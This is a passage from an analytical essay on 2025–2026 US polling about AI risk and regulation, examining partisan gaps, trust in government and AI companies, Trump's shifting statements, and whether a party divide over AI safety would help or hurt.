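- The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 voters in May and June, and about a quarter thought that extinction by AI was likely.

These answers are compatible, because someone can worry about a danger they think will probably never happen. Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm while 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The claim that most Americans fear rogue AI therefore overstates what the polls found.

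The clearest evidence of a growing divide comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. The partisan gap on climate also grew at first mainly through changes among Democrats.

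The 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives. Both parties also contain moderates, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question is probably smaller. In a different 2026 survey by YouGov, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not name AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

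YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans said that the risks of AI were very serious. The survey took place within ten days of Amodei's essay on slowing down and within a week of Trump calling fears of AI a hoax. Respondents may have been thinking of risks such as unemployment. Still, the contrast with Wisconsin's one-point gap suggests that partisans differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry, because Wisconsin's figure combines people who are "somewhat" and very worried, while YouGov's includes only those who called the risks very serious.

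People who think a risk is very serious are more likely to write to a legislator or change their vote over it. If most of them belong to one party, only that party's politicians will have much reason to act, even though most voters in both parties are uneasy.

### Support for rules

Every poll in the table below found that most Republicans want AI rules. Some pollsters have a stake in the subject. Navigator Research works with Democratic firms, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for AI safety rules, and Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question it had asked in December 2025. Fox News (2026) used one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. An opinion article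 in the Star-Telegram reported AIPI's poll. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| What respondents supported | Poll and date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI safety rules even if development is slower | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| More regulation of AI | Navigator, December 2025 | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| More regulation of AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
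| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Putting the public interest first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| A formal review process for AI models | AIPI, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Safety as a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |

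The gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for AI regulation tripled in ten months in Navigator's polls, because Democratic support rose by 11 points and Republican support by only two. The gap narrowed slightly in Annenberg's polls. Republicans did not turn against regulation in either set of polls, whereas their belief in global warming fell sharply after 2008. Independents were the least likely to want more regulation in both of Navigator's polls. A simple left-right divide would instead put them between the two parties.

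Annenberg's question has the widest gap, probably because it also invites a judgement on the people in office. A Republican who wants AI rules may not want to say that a Republican government has "done too little". Quinnipiac avoided this by asking about "independent safety standards", which 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet even if this slowed development. If Republicans were about 30 percent of the sample, more than half of them must have agreed, even if everyone else did.

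Both sides of the preemption fight can cite polls. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 16 percent of likely voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. But when Annenberg asked who should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states. Many people seem to want national rules but oppose removing state laws before those rules exist, which is roughly what Representative Lieu meant by "preempting with nothing".

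The parties differ more on questions that involve other countries. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the Politico poll, people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of countries such as China. A Republican can therefore believe a laboratory's report that a model is dangerous and still oppose a pause, because they think a Chinese model would be worse. Legislators can bargain more easily over how to respond to evidence than over whether it is real.

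### Trust in government and companies

The partisan gap in trust in the government to regulate AI has reversed since a 2024 survey, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 points |
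| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 point |
| US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |

The government figures are poor evidence that AI risk has become partisan. The simplest explanation for them is that a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican was in 2026. People trust the government more on most issues, including AI, when their own party runs it, so these numbers would probably reverse again under a Democratic president.

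The change in attitudes to companies is harder to dismiss, because the companies, unlike the White House, did not change hands in January 2025. Republicans may have warmed to them, and Democrats cooled, because several technology executives had moved closer to Trump. People who trust companies to be careful have less reason to want outside inspectors, so a partisan gap in trust could later lead to a gap in support for rules. But more than half of Republicans still lacked confidence in the companies.

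### Whether voters know their party's position

Partisan coding should show up first in what voters think each party stands for. In September, voters still seemed to have no settled idea of which party handled AI better, since polls pointed in opposite directions. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the subject. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC survey, which let people reject both parties, 39 percent did so, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, and 21 percent trusted Republicans more.

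*Trump and AI* surveyed people on 15 and 16 September, immediately after the president's "hoax" remark. It asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first in AI.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% |
| Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% |
| Not sure | 34% | 30% |

More than a quarter of Republicans thought that President Trump's priority was safety, and nearly a third did not know. Forty-two percent of Republicans were unsure about his handling of AI policy, although every Republican in the poll had an opinion on his overall performance. Republicans who don't know his position cannot follow it. Democrats had a much firmer idea of where Trump stood. Merkley and Stecula found that signals from the opposing party's leaders could move opinion on climate, and Democrats may be forming their position on AI partly in reaction to Trump.

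Republicans have also moved against Trump on the related subject of data centres, whose construction he has promoted throughout his second term. Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent between its spring and summer surveys, while Democratic opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent. Local data centres may be a special case, because people can judge the noise and the electricity bill for themselves. Most people can't judge a model's ability to help make a weapon, so they have to rely on someone else's word.

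Very few experiments seem to have directly measured how party cues affect concern about AI. No well-known study has shown people the same warning about AI, varied whether it came from a Republican or a Democrat or whether it included the word "doomer", and then measured belief in the danger. Claims that the "doomer" label has changed minds therefore rest on guesswork or on analogy with climate change.

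Such an experiment would need to be large. If researchers gave 250 Republicans a warning with a "doomer" label and another 250 the same warning without it, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. With 1,000 Republicans in each group, they could detect a difference of about six. Adding versions with a Republican cue, a Democratic cue and no cue would take another 3,000 people. A polling company could afford this, and it would cost much less than the campaign against Alex Bores.

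There has also been little polling since the November election. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) was a single daily question on 5 November. It asked about AI's effects in general, so it cannot show whether the campaign changed people's views on catastrophic risk or regulation. Repeating the September questions on very serious risks and the pace of AI, now that the advertisements have stopped, would give better evidence.

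### Republicans who criticise the industry

Some of the strongest critics of the AI industry in Washington are Republicans. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring a licence to develop the most advanced models. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems, before release, to a Department of Energy programme that tests for dangers such as loss of human control. The bill is stricter than the RAISE Act, which lets companies judge their own models.

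Marsha Blackburn has focused on children, privacy and performers whose voices and faces AI can copy, and she helped bring about the 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

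Republicans who support AI rules often have different reasons from Democrats who support similar ones. Hawley talks about workers and the power of large technology companies, and Bannon's populist audience already distrusted Silicon Valley. These separate reasons let a Republican support testing without joining a Democratic cause. But the agreement between the parties may be fragile, since a senator whose main concern is children's safety might accept a federal law that protects children and overrides state rules on catastrophic risk.

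Republicans and Democrats in Congress still write some bills together, including the FRONTIER Act and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft on preemption. Democrats are divided too. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger predecessor to SB 53 in 2024, Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, and many Democrats have been willing to accept support from Leading the Future.

Some Republicans also broke with their party to support action on climate change, but John McCain and Newt Gingrich later backed away. So Hawley's and Bannon's concern about AI risk shows that the party has no fixed position now, but it's weak evidence about where the party will stand in 2028. Their position would become much harder to hold if Trump started treating support for AI safety rules as disloyalty, as he treated Anthropic's contract terms.

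### Trump's statements, June to November 2026

Trump's position has moved back and forth. On 2 June he signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review, according to the Star-Telegram. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He has argued that the United States must beat China in the AI race, according to *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) in Raw Story, a left-leaning news site.

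In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

His policy changed less than his language. Each time he put competition with China ahead of binding rules, and a voluntary review in June is consistent with opposing "robust regulation" in November. But his account of the facts changed. "Hoax", which Senator Inhofe and later Trump himself also used about global warming, implies that the danger does not exist, while "bad elements" implies that there is something to manage. A supporter who follows the November version can accept evidence that a model is dangerous and still argue about how much regulation it justifies.

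The change may have been a response to public opinion. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, which allowed people to say they were unsure, 52 percent disapproved. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), thought that his administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. He could change his mind again after another dispute with a company he dislikes. His conflicting messages give Republicans who want to follow him little guidance, which may partly explain why so many could not say what his priority was.

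### Whether a party divide would be harmful

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to keep the subject out of party politics. Public First seeks allies in both parties, while Bores tried to unite Democrats against the industry's donors.

Those who fear a divide point to climate policy, where national rules have come and gone with each change of president. AI rules may be even more vulnerable to this. A dangerous model could appear under a president of either party, so a safety law that only works while its supporters are in office would protect the public about half the time. International agreements also need wide support, because a treaty requires two thirds of the Senate and other governments would have little reason to rely on a promise to limit training runs if the next president might drop it.

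The opposing case is that one party has won much major policy almost alone. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's main financial regulation law. Both laws are still in force, although Congress has since loosened parts of Dodd-Frank. Republicans failed to repeal the health law in 2017, when they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

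Large majorities of both parties have told pollsters for years that they want AI regulation, but there is still no federal law on catastrophic risk. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI among their top two issues. A legislator loses few votes by ignoring a cause that most voters support only mildly. If one party made AI safety a central promise, its voters would expect results and its leaders would have to spend time on it. Democratic-controlled legislatures passed the two best-known state laws on frontier models, in California and New York.

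The health law is a misleading comparison in one respect. By 2017, millions of people had insurance to lose, and they made repeal painful. A law that prevents a catastrophe has no such defenders, because nobody can point to a disaster they were spared. Its opponents would be companies that can measure exactly what it costs them. The climate law of 2022 is a closer match, and a discouraging one. Much of the investment it encouraged went to Republican districts, and their representatives mostly voted to cut it anyway.

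The choice also depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Until January 2029, any federal AI safety law needs Trump's signature or the many Republican votes needed to override his veto, so anyone who expects dangerous systems within two years has a strong reason to keep Republican support. Someone who thinks the serious risks are ten years away has more time to let Democrats adopt the issue now and pass a law when they next control the government. That would probably lose Republican support in the meantime, and it assumes that Democrats will win.

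The testing of AI models might stay nonpartisan even if the parties fight over the rules that depend on it. Navigator found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. If such experts tested the models, a Republican could oppose a bill without disputing their findings. But the scientists on the United Nations climate panel were also independent experts, and they still came under partisan attack once their conclusions supported one party's bill.
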